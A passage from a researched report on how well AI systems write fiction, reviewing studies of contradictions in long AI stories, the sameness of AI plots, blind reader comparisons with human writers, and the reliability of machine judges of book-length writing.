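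A good opening can also hide plot holes. In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov planted plot holes in human stories and asked models to find them. The models struggled, and did worse as the stories got longer. When models summarized human stories, the rate of detected plot holes rose by more than 50%, and when they wrote new versions of the stories, it more than doubled. A harness that relies on a model to check its own book could therefore introduce mistakes and then overlook them.

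### Counting contradictions

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written stories contradict themselves. They gave 2,000 prompts to 21 systems and asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. A language model then checked the stories for 19 kinds of inconsistency, such as a changed name or an impossible journey. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 0.113 inconsistencies per 10,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520, and the worst system had 3.664.

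The number of contradictions rose roughly in proportion to the story's length. They tended to appear around the middle and to conflict with facts from the first third. Geographical details were especially prone to contradiction, and on average 31% of the story separated such a detail from the text that contradicted it.

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation* extended the count to 100,000 words. It compared NSTAgent with a simpler harness in which the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. NSTAgent has the model keep separate entries for each character's situation, past events and unresolved plot points, such as an unexplained clue, and also lets it search earlier chapters. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words.

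| Story length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

In one story, a Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961, but the summary later gives her birth year as "approximately 1963", and near the end of the book she gives the date as 6 February 1963. The mistake matters because the plot depends on people's birth dates. NSTAgent's entries are less likely to drift because the model can leave the old ones alone, but a mistake in an entry can persist. In one horror story, a Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane and kept the new name.

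If contradictions were equally likely between any two sections of a book, a story ten times as long would have about ten times as many per 10,000 words. With the summary, the rate rose by only 29% for one model and 41% for the other, and with NSTAgent it barely changed. These results fit the constant-error model better, at least for harnesses that keep some record of the story. At a roughly steady rate, a model that makes a few mistakes in a short story will make dozens in a novel.

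The number of contradictions found in a novel depends on the judge. At GPT-5's rate in Li and colleagues' test, a 90,000-word novel would contain about one contradiction, while at the rate for NSTAgent with GPT-5.6 Luna, it would contain about 65. The newer model is very unlikely to be that much worse. The two projects used different judges, instructions and ways of counting, and in one check a change to the instructions nearly tripled the number of contradictions reported.

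The two judges err in opposite directions. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and their judge found 55% of them, so the real error rates in their test are probably higher than the reported ones. NSTAgent's developers planted 120 glaring contradictions, some with about 100,000 words between the two halves, and their judge caught every one. But it wrongly flagged 79% of harmless pairs of statements and typically listed one planted contradiction under about four headings, so NSTAgent's totals are probably too high.

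People may not notice most contradictions. Two professional web novelists also read Li and colleagues' 200 stories and found only 17% of the planted errors. They were paid a dollar a story and finished within two days, so they had little incentive to read carefully. But many people read thrillers just as quickly, and a minor contradiction, such as a wrong eye color in chapter 30, may harm a novel less than a dull chapter does.

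### When every story makes the same choices

An AI-written novel can be free of contradictions and still read like every other AI novel. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) looked for this sameness by comparing how people and models build stories. They took 10,272 human short stories from books and had a model work out a premise for each. Five other models then wrote stories from the premises. After a few refusals, the total was 61,608 stories of about 5,000 words each, including the human ones.

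The researchers wanted to compare the choices behind a story separately from its style. They had one model compare 600 of the stories and propose questions about them, such as how often a story jumps in time or whether the narrator explains the moral. Another model answered the questions for every story. The researchers then removed the questions about style, which left 257, and trained a simple classifier to tell human stories from AI ones using only the answers.

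The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2%, which is not the same as getting 93.2% of the stories right. An F1 score is calculated for one group at a time:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the human group, precision is the share of stories labeled human that are human, and recall is the share of human stories that the classifier labels correctly. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two groups. It is useful here because five-sixths of the stories were AI-written. A classifier that labeled every story AI would be right 83% of the time. Its F1 would be 91% for AI stories but zero for human ones, for a macro-F1 of about 45%.

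Programs that read the text itself scored even higher, up to 99.9%, so style is still the easiest way to recognize an AI story, though it is also easy to change. After a model edited clichés and purple prose out of 278 stories by Google's Gemini, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. An editor would have to change what happens in the story and how it unfolds to avoid detection by the classifier.

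Many of the differences will be familiar to people who have read AI fiction. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. Subplots were absent from 79% of the AI stories and 57% of the human ones. The AI stories also described emotions as physical sensations much more often, giving a character a tight chest where a human author might just write that the character was afraid. Human authors more often left the ending ambiguous or told events out of order.

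The five models also resembled one another. In the researchers' measurements, even the two least similar models were closer to each other, on average, than any model was to the human authors. For each premise, the researchers ranked the six stories by how unusual their combination of choices was. The human story was the most unusual 57.8% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

Some of this gap is probably due to how the comparison was set up. The human stories came from many authors and had appeared in published books, perhaps partly because an editor found them original. Each AI group came from a single model. A fairer test of variety might compare one model with one prolific author. The stories are also much shorter than novels, and a book has more room for subplots. But these objections don't explain why models from five companies are so alike.

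Readers can detect sameness only by comparing several books, whereas a careful reader can find incoherence, such as a contradiction, in a single one. Each book may be sound on its own, so a reader's first AI novel could seem fresh and the tenth tiresome. Neither a harness that tracks birth dates nor a reviewing agent that sees only the current manuscript addresses this problem.

Sameness also weakens the argument for generating many drafts, which assumes that drafts succeed or fail independently. If fifty drafts all suffer from the same tidy plot and explained moral, they are hardly more likely than a single draft to include a good novel. An editor would do better with ten very different drafts.

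### Crediting the model or the harness

Every system that writes a whole book combines a model with a procedure, and the result can depend heavily on the procedure. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* includes a test of this, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote 10,000-word stories in five ways. A machine judge scored their quality out of 10.

| Method | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Quality | Cost per story |
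|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no harness | 9.3 | 8.7 | $0.02 |
| DOME, which stores facts in a network | 16.8 | 4.9 | $0.76 |
| StoryWriter, several cooperating agents | 11.8 | 7.4 | $0.07 |
| Summary after each chapter | 9.2 | 8.9 | $0.19 |
| NSTAgent | 6.4 | 9.0 | $0.17 |

DOME, the most expensive harness, made the stories much worse than using no harness, although the researchers tried it on only 20 prompts. Someone who had seen only the DOME stories would have badly underestimated the model. NSTAgent reduced contradictions by about a third. With GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent and the plain summary did about equally well at this length, and NSTAgent did better only in longer stories.

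A good harness can't make up for a weak model either. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, produced 15.6 contradictions per 10,000 words in NSTAgent and scored 4.8 for quality. Training it inside the harness reduced the contradictions by about a fifth. When a model has been trained in a particular harness, it is even harder to tell whether the model or the harness is responsible for the results.

The plan also matters, and it can come from a person. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o reduce human stories to outlines and write new stories from the outlines alone. In English, the new stories scored 3.65 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 2.91 for stories that GPT-4o had planned itself. Human stories from the web scored 4.08, and prizewinning ones scored 4.60. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of AI stories covered different genres, but it suggests that using a human plan closed much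 of the gap between AI and human stories.

Harnesses also change over time. AutoFiction's developers changed their pipeline while they were publishing books, so a reader who prefers the later ones can't tell whether the model or the extra rounds of review improved them. Running every new model in the same harness would make comparisons cleaner for forecasters. The comparisons would still be biased, because a harness designed around the weaknesses of 2026 models might limit better ones.

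## What human readers say in blind comparisons

In a blind comparison, readers rate texts or choose between two without knowing whether a person, a model or a harness produced them. This avoids the arguments about sales and disclosure that complicate the bestseller forecasts, but most blind comparisons use texts shorter than a school essay.

### Fourteen tests for a short story

Experts clearly preferred human fiction in *Art or Artifice?* (2023), which adapts the Torrance tests, a standard measure of creative thinking, to short stories. Eight people who write or teach fiction proposed 126 ways to measure a story's creativity, and the researchers condensed these into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels earned and whether the story avoids clichés. Ten experts applied the tests to 48 stories and explained each answer. They agreed only moderately on individual tests but strongly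 on how many a story passed in total. Stories by professionals passed three to ten times as many tests as stories by the models of the time.

Models have improved a good deal since then, but their fiction may not have kept pace. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, concludes from more recent research that the same weaknesses persist. In one of her examples, Rettberg and Wigers had one model write 11,800 stories from a single kind of prompt. Most had the same plot, in which someone in a small town solves a minor problem by reconnecting with tradition and organizing a community event. Elkins also warns that such experiments often use default settings and generic prompts, so the results may reflect those choices as much as the model's ability.

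AI writing looks much better in ratings from non-experts. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a dataset of fiction posted online in response to prompts, with 100 stories written by five models. People who didn't know the source rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. The AI stories scored significantly higher for authenticity (3.50 against 3.27) and elaboration (3.54 against 3.17). Scores for the other nine qualities, including creativity, did not differ significantly.

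The professionals in *Art or Artifice?* were much stronger competition than people who post stories online for fun, and the judges were different too, so these results don't establish that AI went from losing badly to drawing level in three years.

### Prompted and fine-tuned imitations

The most detailed blind comparison used stronger human writers. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs and paid them $75 per passage. The writers wrote up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 famous authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. They had no time limit and received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what should happen in the passage.

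GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, received the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They trained each model to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passages that the models would have to imitate in the test out of the training data.

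The 28 writers also judged the passages as experts, though never their own work, and 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain judged them as general readers. They read pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they saw the original author's passage as well and chose which of the two was closer to it in style. Together, they made 10,920 choices.

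Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where a number above 1 favors AI. These can make a preference look larger than it is. They compare the odds that readers choose the AI passage with the odds that they choose the human one, and every win for one side is also a loss for the other. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, then

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))<sup>2</sup>

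An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose AI 74% of the time, or a little under three times for every human win, not eight. The table gives both odds ratios and percentages. The percentages for the prompted models are converted from the odds ratios, and those for the fine-tuned models are the published estimates.

| Models | Readers | Better written: odds ratio | AI chosen | Closer in style: odds ratio | AI chosen |
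|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Experts | 0.13 | 27% | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 16.65 | 80% |

With prompting alone, the experts strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers thought the AI passages were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, though the experts' preference for their writing quality was modest (95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%).

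A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports majority verdicts for the same kinds of pairs, each judged by three experts and five general readers. A majority of the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, but the AI passage in 62% of the fine-tuned pairs. These figures are more lopsided than the individual choices partly because majority voting magnifies a preference. If three independent judges each have a 73.5% chance of choosing the human passage, a majority will choose it about 83% of the time.

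### Why fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict

The two conditions differ in more than fine-tuning, since the prompted test included three models and 20 more authors. But when each author is compared separately, readers chose the AI passage more often after fine-tuning for 24 of the 30 authors, and the median gain in writing quality was 13 percentage points. The gain was no larger for authors with more text to train on.

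The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning removed habits that experts disliked. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that the detector rated as more machine-like, while the rating made little difference to general readers' choices. Cliché density explained about 16% of this link for the experts, and clichés together with two other measured features of style explained only about a quarter. After fine-tuning, cliché density explained almost none of the link.

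The experts may also have marked down AI prose because they recognized it. Nobody told them who had written each passage, but someone who has read a lot of ChatGPT's fiction might be able to tell. If so, fine-tuning may have helped partly by making the AI's prose harder to recognize. The experiment can't show whether the experts disliked the writing itself or marked it down because they suspected an AI wrote it.

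In explaining their choices, general readers tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, while the experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the characters' inner lives and what particular images contributed. One general reader objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. But when Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the experts after revealing which passages were by AI, one admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability". Many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

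Both tests started with GPT-4o, which is the most important detail for forecasting. The experts' verdict changed after extra training, without a new generation of models. That training and the generation of 100,000 words together cost a median of $81 per author. A forecast extrapolated from GPT-4o's ordinary prose would have put the experts' approval too far in the future, so Elkins's warning about default settings seems justified.

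The comparison was somewhat uneven because each human writer had 20 passages to learn from, while each fine-tuned model had an author's entire work. This difference matters most for the style results. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so the experiment doesn't show that AI would beat the same people writing in their own voices, let alone the authors they imitated. Chakrabarty and Dhillon left the original passages out of the comparison because readers might have recognized them or found them online.

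### One format, two models

These experiments differ too much to show how fast AI fiction is improving. Measuring that requires repeating a test with a newer model, as the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence has done with flash fiction (very short stories).

Lawrence (2023), in *AI writing results*, asked visitors to his blog to rate eight stories and guess which were AI-written. Four were by published authors and four by ChatGPT 4. Each poll drew 374 to 911 votes. A human story came first, but AI stories came second and third. For another AI story, Lawrence had asked for 19th-century language, which readers disliked, so its low score may be due more to his prompt than to the model.

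Lawrence repeated the test in August 2025 with stories of about 350 words about a demon. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, from AI Central, identifies the new model as ChatGPT 5. The human authors were Lawrence, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, who had sold about 15 million books between them. *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) reports that an AI story came first this time and that the AI stories had the higher average. Between 1,129 and about 3,000 people voted on each question. As a group, they judged correctly whether a human or an AI wrote three of the stories, were wrong about three, and were too evenly divided to call the other two.

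Lawrence's results don't support the claim in AI Central's subtitle that "3 of 4 readers preferred AI", because he reported star ratings, not how many readers preferred AI.

AI stories went from overlapping with the human ones to beating them on average, as one would expect from a better model, but the prompt and the human authors had also changed. The new authors were more successful but mostly wrote long series, and Lawrence pointed out that flash fiction wasn't their strength. A cleaner test would keep the 2023 human stories and have each new model write to the same prompt, although a newer model might have seen those stories in training. Eight stories are also too few to measure a rate of progress, however many people vote, because one unusually weak AI story could have reversed the result.

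A story can beat the human entries and still be bad. The blog post *AIs can beat human fiction writers* describes only one of the eight stories, a human one, as competently written, and most of the others, including the readers' favorite, as atrocious. Its author thinks this is because people are bad at writing and reading flash fiction.

Lawrence chose this format because he thought AI was most likely to compete in it. He would have expected the humans to win unanimously if the same people had read eight novellas of 20,000 words. Lawrence (2025) also describes an AI-written book that someone had misrepresented to him. He didn't find it terrible page by page, but he found it awful as a whole because it repeated itself and lost track of its plot.

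### Adding an "AI-written" label

Lawrence says he will never read AI fiction for pleasure, because he sees no reason to read something that nobody took the trouble to write. Blind tests leave out this objection, so they may overstate how well the same texts would do if readers knew AI wrote them.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) showed people the same text under different labels to isolate the effect of the label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two summer stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one story, with a human author named, Claude named as the author, or no author mentioned. The analysis covers 254 people who understood the story and remembered the label. It excludes another 43 who misremembered the label within minutes.

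On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The label had a much larger effect on how long people thought the story had taken to write and refine, which was about 148 minutes with the human label and about six with the AI label. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, although this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

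The effect was small on average, but it also varied with readers' opinions of AI. People with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labeled as AI-written than one labeled as human-written, while people with a high opinion of it showed no such preference.

The experiment was too small to detect a slight penalty, and readers had little at stake because a 200-word story takes less than a minute to read. Someone choosing a novel commits several hours and usually some money, and may care more about whether an author put effort into it. Earlier research often found a penalty for AI, but Todasco and Cesare point out that much of it compared different human and AI works, so differences between the works could explain the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider it an open question whether their readers would still have preferred the AI writing if they had known it was AI.

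### From a passage to a whole book

A 450-word passage is half a percent of an ordinary novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend this length by arguing that a writer has to sustain voice and quality throughout a longer work, so a good passage is a building block for a good book. That is reasonable, but their instructions also told every writer and model what should happen, so nobody had to invent a plot, decide when to reveal a secret or write an ending.

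Elkins argues that long fiction is difficult for models partly because later events have to change the meaning of earlier details. A good twist surprises the reader but seems inevitable in hindsight. Russell and colleagues found that revelations in human stories tended to require a deeper reinterpretation of earlier scenes than revelations in AI stories did. A 450-word passage rarely has room for such a twist.

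Chakrabarty and colleagues also compare costs at novel length. The median cost of 100,000 words of AI text is $81, about 0.3% of the $25,000 their human writers would charge for the same length. They note that the $81 excludes the human work of turning the raw text into a publishable novel. Their readers judged only passages, so the preferences don't cover a novel-length draft.

Even when researchers generate whole books, readers may see only parts of them. For *MULTIGHOSTBENCH*, Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026) generated 928 books in six languages, averaging about 59,000 words each, to test programs that identify which model wrote a text. As an initial quality check, they asked volunteers to judge some of the novels by one model, Gemini Pro. Two volunteers judged each of these novels from five randomly chosen passages, answering five questions about each passage and five about the book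 as a whole.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the passages averaged 4.45 for coherence and 3.73 for engagement. Whole books scored lower, at 4.16 and 3.25. Greco and colleagues conclude that the results indicate adequate quality for the books in the collection, but they acknowledge that the evaluation was limited.

The human evaluation was very limited. The whole-book scores in each language are all whole or half points, which is what two people rating a single book would produce, so the readers probably judged only six of the 928 books. The books' scores differed widely, with the English one scoring 4.0 for engagement and the Russian one 1.5. Readers had to rate how surprising the ending was, although the five random passages they read may not have included it. They also had to rate the story's coherence from these samples alone, so they could have missed the contradictions and repeated scenes that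 spoil long AI fiction.

The reason for such shortcuts is easy to calculate. At 250 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes 360 minutes, or six hours, to read. If 30 people each read 20 novels, the total is

20 × 30 × 6 = 3,600 hours

At the $15 an hour that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their general readers, that comes to $54,000. They paid experts $75 to judge the writing in ten pairs of passages, or up to 9,000 words. At that rate per word, experts would cost $750 per novel and $450,000 for the whole project.

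This money buys little evidence. If the 20 novels form ten pairs, each with one human and one AI book, 3,600 hours of reading produce only 300 comparisons. *Readers Prefer* collected 10,920 choices with at most about 820 hours of reading at the same speed. Three hundred comparisons may be enough to show a clear preference within the ten pairs, but ten pairs are too few to represent fiction in general.

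Researchers could reduce the cost by letting people stop whenever they liked and recording how far they got. Abandoning a book is a more natural way to judge it than giving it a score out of five. But readers who gave up on page 40 couldn't judge the ending, so some people would still have to finish.

A few projects, such as AutoFiction, have begun to collect judgments of complete books. Elkins's laboratory is also evaluating complete AI novels, and has found in preliminary work that the same model produces markedly different fiction depending on how people access it, prompt it and organize the work. A proper test of AI novels would therefore need several workflows as well as several models, and each extra workflow adds hundreds or thousands of hours of reading.

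### Experts, genre readers and the public

Even with unlimited reading time, researchers would have to choose between expert and general readers as judges. Experts have the advantage of agreeing with one another more. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For writing quality, kappa among experts was 0.41 on the prompted passages and 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones. Among general readers, it was 0.08 and 0.12.

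General readers agreed little with one another, but their average preference can still be meaningful. About 20 of them judged each pair, and a slight preference shared by many people can be real even if they often disagree about particular passages. However, knowing one reader's choice doesn't help much in predicting what the next reader will like. The experts may have agreed partly because they had similar training. All of them lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35 years old, and nearly all had studied in the same kind of program.

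The public's preferences also depend on the kind of writing. The New York Times ran a quiz in March 2026 in which readers chose between passages from well-known works and versions by Claude. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred AI. The online post *Problems with AI prose* gives the results for each passage:

| Passage | Preferred the human text | Preferred Claude's version |
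|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Fantasy, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Science writing, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Historical fiction, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Poetry, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

These figures average 51% for AI, not 54%, perhaps because they come from a different stage of the voting. Either way, AI's lead comes from the science passage. Readers slightly preferred the human writing on the three fiction passages. Claude also had the original to work from, so the quiz tested how well it could rewrite a good passage, not whether it could come up with one.

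Genre readers may be the best judges of most commercial novels, because they buy them and know what makes a romance or mystery satisfying. The closest evidence comes from Lawrence's voters, many of whom presumably read fantasy. But he thought they preferred books to short stories, and the pieces they judged were 350 words each. None of these experiments asked regular romance readers to compare complete romances.

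The right judge depends on the claim being tested. Literary experts are a sensible choice for Marcus and Brundage's "Pulitzer-caliber" books, while editors can decide whether a manuscript is publishable. For a novel meant to be popular, readers of that genre are a better choice, even if experts think the prose is bad.

General readers preferred the writing of 2024 models to that of trained writers given the same instructions, while experts preferred the human writers by nearly three to one. Anyone forecasting when AI will "write as well as people" therefore has to specify whose judgment counts.

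## Machine judges of book-length writing

Reading whole novels takes people so long that researchers often use a machine judge, a language model that scores or compares pieces of writing. Twenty novels come to about 2.4 million tokens, which a model could read for $12 at an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. But a chatbot's answer is usually a few paragraphs long, and a judge that can compare two such answers may not be able to compare two novels.

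### Three ways to score a novel

The simplest method is to give the judge the whole book at once, but models miss a lot when they read this way. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), Deng, Lee and colleagues gave eight models complete novels, averaging 101,000 tokens, and asked questions about particular passages. The models struggled most with fine details, and their answers also depended on where in the book the passage was. A judge with these weaknesses could overlook a subplot that stops making sense in chapter 20.

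Yang and Jin compared three ways of dividing the work of judging a book in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*. In the first, the judge scores each chapter separately, using a summary of the plot so far, and the book's score is the average. The judge reads every page, but in a 30-chapter book, a disastrous last chapter counts for only a thirtieth of the score.

In the second, the judge keeps a running verdict and revises it after each chapter. This is closer to how people read, but an early mistake can affect every later verdict.

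The third method is to condense the book into a plot summary, a character analysis and excerpts that show the style, and have the judge score those. It is the cheapest of the three if the judge scores a book several times, because the same condensed version can be reused.

### A test on 600 new novels

Yang and Jin's collection, LongStoryEval, contains 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, too recent for the judges to have seen them in training. The books average 121,000 tokens. Yang and Jin measure the judges against each book's average rating on Goodreads, a website where readers give books one to five stars. They set aside 150 of the books for the test.

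They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which compares the order in which the judge and the readers rank the books:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose readers rank four novels A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D. Four books form six pairs. The judge orders five pairs as the readers do and reverses only B and C, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1, and random guessing gives about 0.

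The table shows the results for the overall score. The last column converts the first figure in each row into the share of pairs that the judge ordered the same way the readers did, ignoring ties.

| Method | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book in one pass | 0.06 | 0.05 | 53% |
| Running verdict | 0.11 | 0.12 | 55% |
| Summary | 0.13 | 0.14 | 57% |
| Average of chapter scores | 0.15 | 0.15 | 58% |
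| NovelCritique, from a summary | 0.28 | – | 64% |

With 150 books, a judge that guessed at random would score within about 0.11 of zero in 95% of tests. Reading the book in one pass was therefore not detectably better than guessing. The difference between chapter scores and summaries is too small to show which is better, so the cheaper method seems the sensible choice. Using summaries written by the smaller GPT-4o-mini made no significant difference.

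Yang and Jin trained a model called NovelCritique to judge novels by fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 176,000 Goodreads reviews of the other 450 books. It beat every other combination of model and method, overall and on each of the eight aspects the judges scored. Even so, it would pick the higher-rated of two novels only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The general-purpose models in this test were all trained on data from before 2024, so a correlation of 0.15 is a poor estimate of what a 2026 model could achieve.

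### What the star ratings measure

Goodreads ratings are an imperfect standard because readers choose which books to read and rate. Most people who rate the fifth volume of a fantasy series presumably liked the first four, so that volume may get a higher average than a better book whose readers included many it didn't suit. Fans of different genres may also use the stars differently. Yang and Jin found that people with moderate opinions were less likely to write a review. They corrected NovelCritique's training data for this and for strict and generous reviewers, but the test uses the plain average.

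This makes NovelCritique's lead harder to interpret. All the judges received each book's title, genres and premise, but only NovelCritique was trained on Goodreads reviews. It may have learned what kinds of books Goodreads users like as well as how to recognize a good one. Comparing books only within a genre would help separate these explanations, as would testing how well a model predicts the ratings with no information about the story beyond its premise. The other judges' low scores are ambiguous too, because a judge could recognize good books and still disagree with Goodreads users.

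Scores for plot and characters tracked the ratings better than scores for writing did. When GPT-4o scored the books chapter by chapter, the correlation was 0.14 for plot, 0.17 for characters, 0.10 for writing and 0.08 for the world of the story. NovelCritique's correlations were higher and showed a smaller gap, with 0.27 for both plot and characters and 0.24 for writing.

Yang and Jin suggest that most of the books are about equally well written, apart from a few exceptional ones. Models may also be worse at judging prose than plot. Either way, the result doesn't show that prose hardly matters in AI novels, because published books have been edited and an unedited AI draft could be much worse than any of them.

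### Judges from 2026

Researchers have mostly tested newer judges on smaller tasks. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.5 and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Mini, as predictors of how suspenseful or funny people found a story at successive points. The choice of model made little difference to how well the scores matched the average reader's. The scoring scale mattered more, and judges were better at predicting whether suspense or humor would rise or fall at the next point when they used a finer scale. The researchers chose GPT-5.4 Mini with a scale from 0 to 100, partly to save money.

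Machine judges do well on narrow questions. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), three judges looked for contradictions in AI-written stories, and their majority verdict matched human labels 85.7% of the time. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge answered questions such as whether a story was complete, followed its prompt and belonged to a particular genre. It agreed with people 89.9% of the time, while people agreed with one another 91.6%.

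Such comparisons can make a machine judge look better than a person when it is only as good. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree 68% of the time. A machine judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the majority about 74% of the time, because the majority is more reliable than any one person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) corrected for this in software engineering by comparing each judge with a person whose own answer was excluded from the group's answer. On three collections of tasks, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline.

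None of these tests asked a judge to rank whole novels. The best evidence on that still comes from LongStoryEval and its older models.

### How the public rankings work

EQ-Bench, a website that tests language models, ranks them on long-form writing based on 12 stories of eight chapters each. The chapters are about 1,000 words long, so a complete story is about 8,000 words, just long enough to be a novelette by SFWA's rules. In 2025, one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models judged the stories on 14 criteria.

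EQ-Bench has also tested the judges. In Judgemark, described in EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, a model scores stories by 19 other models on 36 narrow criteria. The results show how much each judge favors itself and related models, and how closely its ranking matches one based on people's votes for chatbots. A close match is only indirect evidence that the judge agrees with readers, who may like a chatbot for its answers about cooking but dislike its fiction.

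The site also runs a test of shorter pieces, with 32 prompts. LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* puts xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking first in that test, with an Elo rating of 1,721.9. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and the runner-up, an ordinary version of Grok-4.1, is 13.3 points behind. By the standard formula,

P(leader wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−13.3/400</sup>)

the leader should win only 52% of their comparisons. The list is also a poor guide to the best writers of December 2026. It covers only 13 models, its leader is from 2025, and it ranks the two Elo ratings alongside another model's percentage score.

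*WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compares models with human authors, using 4,000 popular Chinese web novels. A model summarized ten consecutive chapters from each novel, and the models being tested wrote new chapters from some of these summaries. DeepSeek-V3 scored the results on eight qualities, and each model's final score is the percentage of human novels it matched or beat. Qwen3-235B-A22B came first with 99.9%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 99.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 99.0%.

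These percentages don't show that AI can write better novels than nearly all web novelists. Most models wrote only 800 to 1,200 words per chapter, and they worked from a summary of what happened in a human author's chapter. Their instructions also listed the eight qualities, which the human authors had never seen. Two of the qualities reward frequent metaphors and sensory details, and AI fiction already tends to have plenty of the latter. Ten of the 24 models scored above 96%, which leaves hardly any room to measure progress.

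Lin and colleagues checked the machine ranking against human opinion. Three people scored chapters by 15 models, split into three groups of five. Within the groups, the average Kendall correlation between the human and machine rankings was 0.87. The rankings disagreed about one of the ten pairs of models in each of two groups and about none in the third.

This result is compatible with the much lower correlation for novels because ranking models is easier than ranking individual texts. Suppose a judge picks the better of two stories only 55% of the time. Over 1,000 independent comparisons between two models, the better model will still win the majority more than 99% of the time. But averaging removes only random mistakes. If the judge is biased toward overwritten prose, more comparisons will make its rankings more consistently wrong.

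LitBench ranks judges by how often they agree with people about which of two stories is better. It contains 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and specialized judges were trained on another 43,827 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge in the original test, chose the same story as people 73% of the time. That corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.46, about three times GPT-4o's best result on whole novels. But the two tests used different models and different standards, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone.

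### Length, style and generosity

Machine judges often prefer longer texts, and when they compare two texts directly, they may also favor one because of its position. Researchers can control for position by running each comparison twice with the order swapped. Length is harder to separate from quality because a longer chapter has more room for detail. In WebNovelBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote much longer chapters than most other models, and both finished in the top five. Lin and colleagues didn't think length had made a major difference, but suggested that future versions of the benchmark could correct for it.

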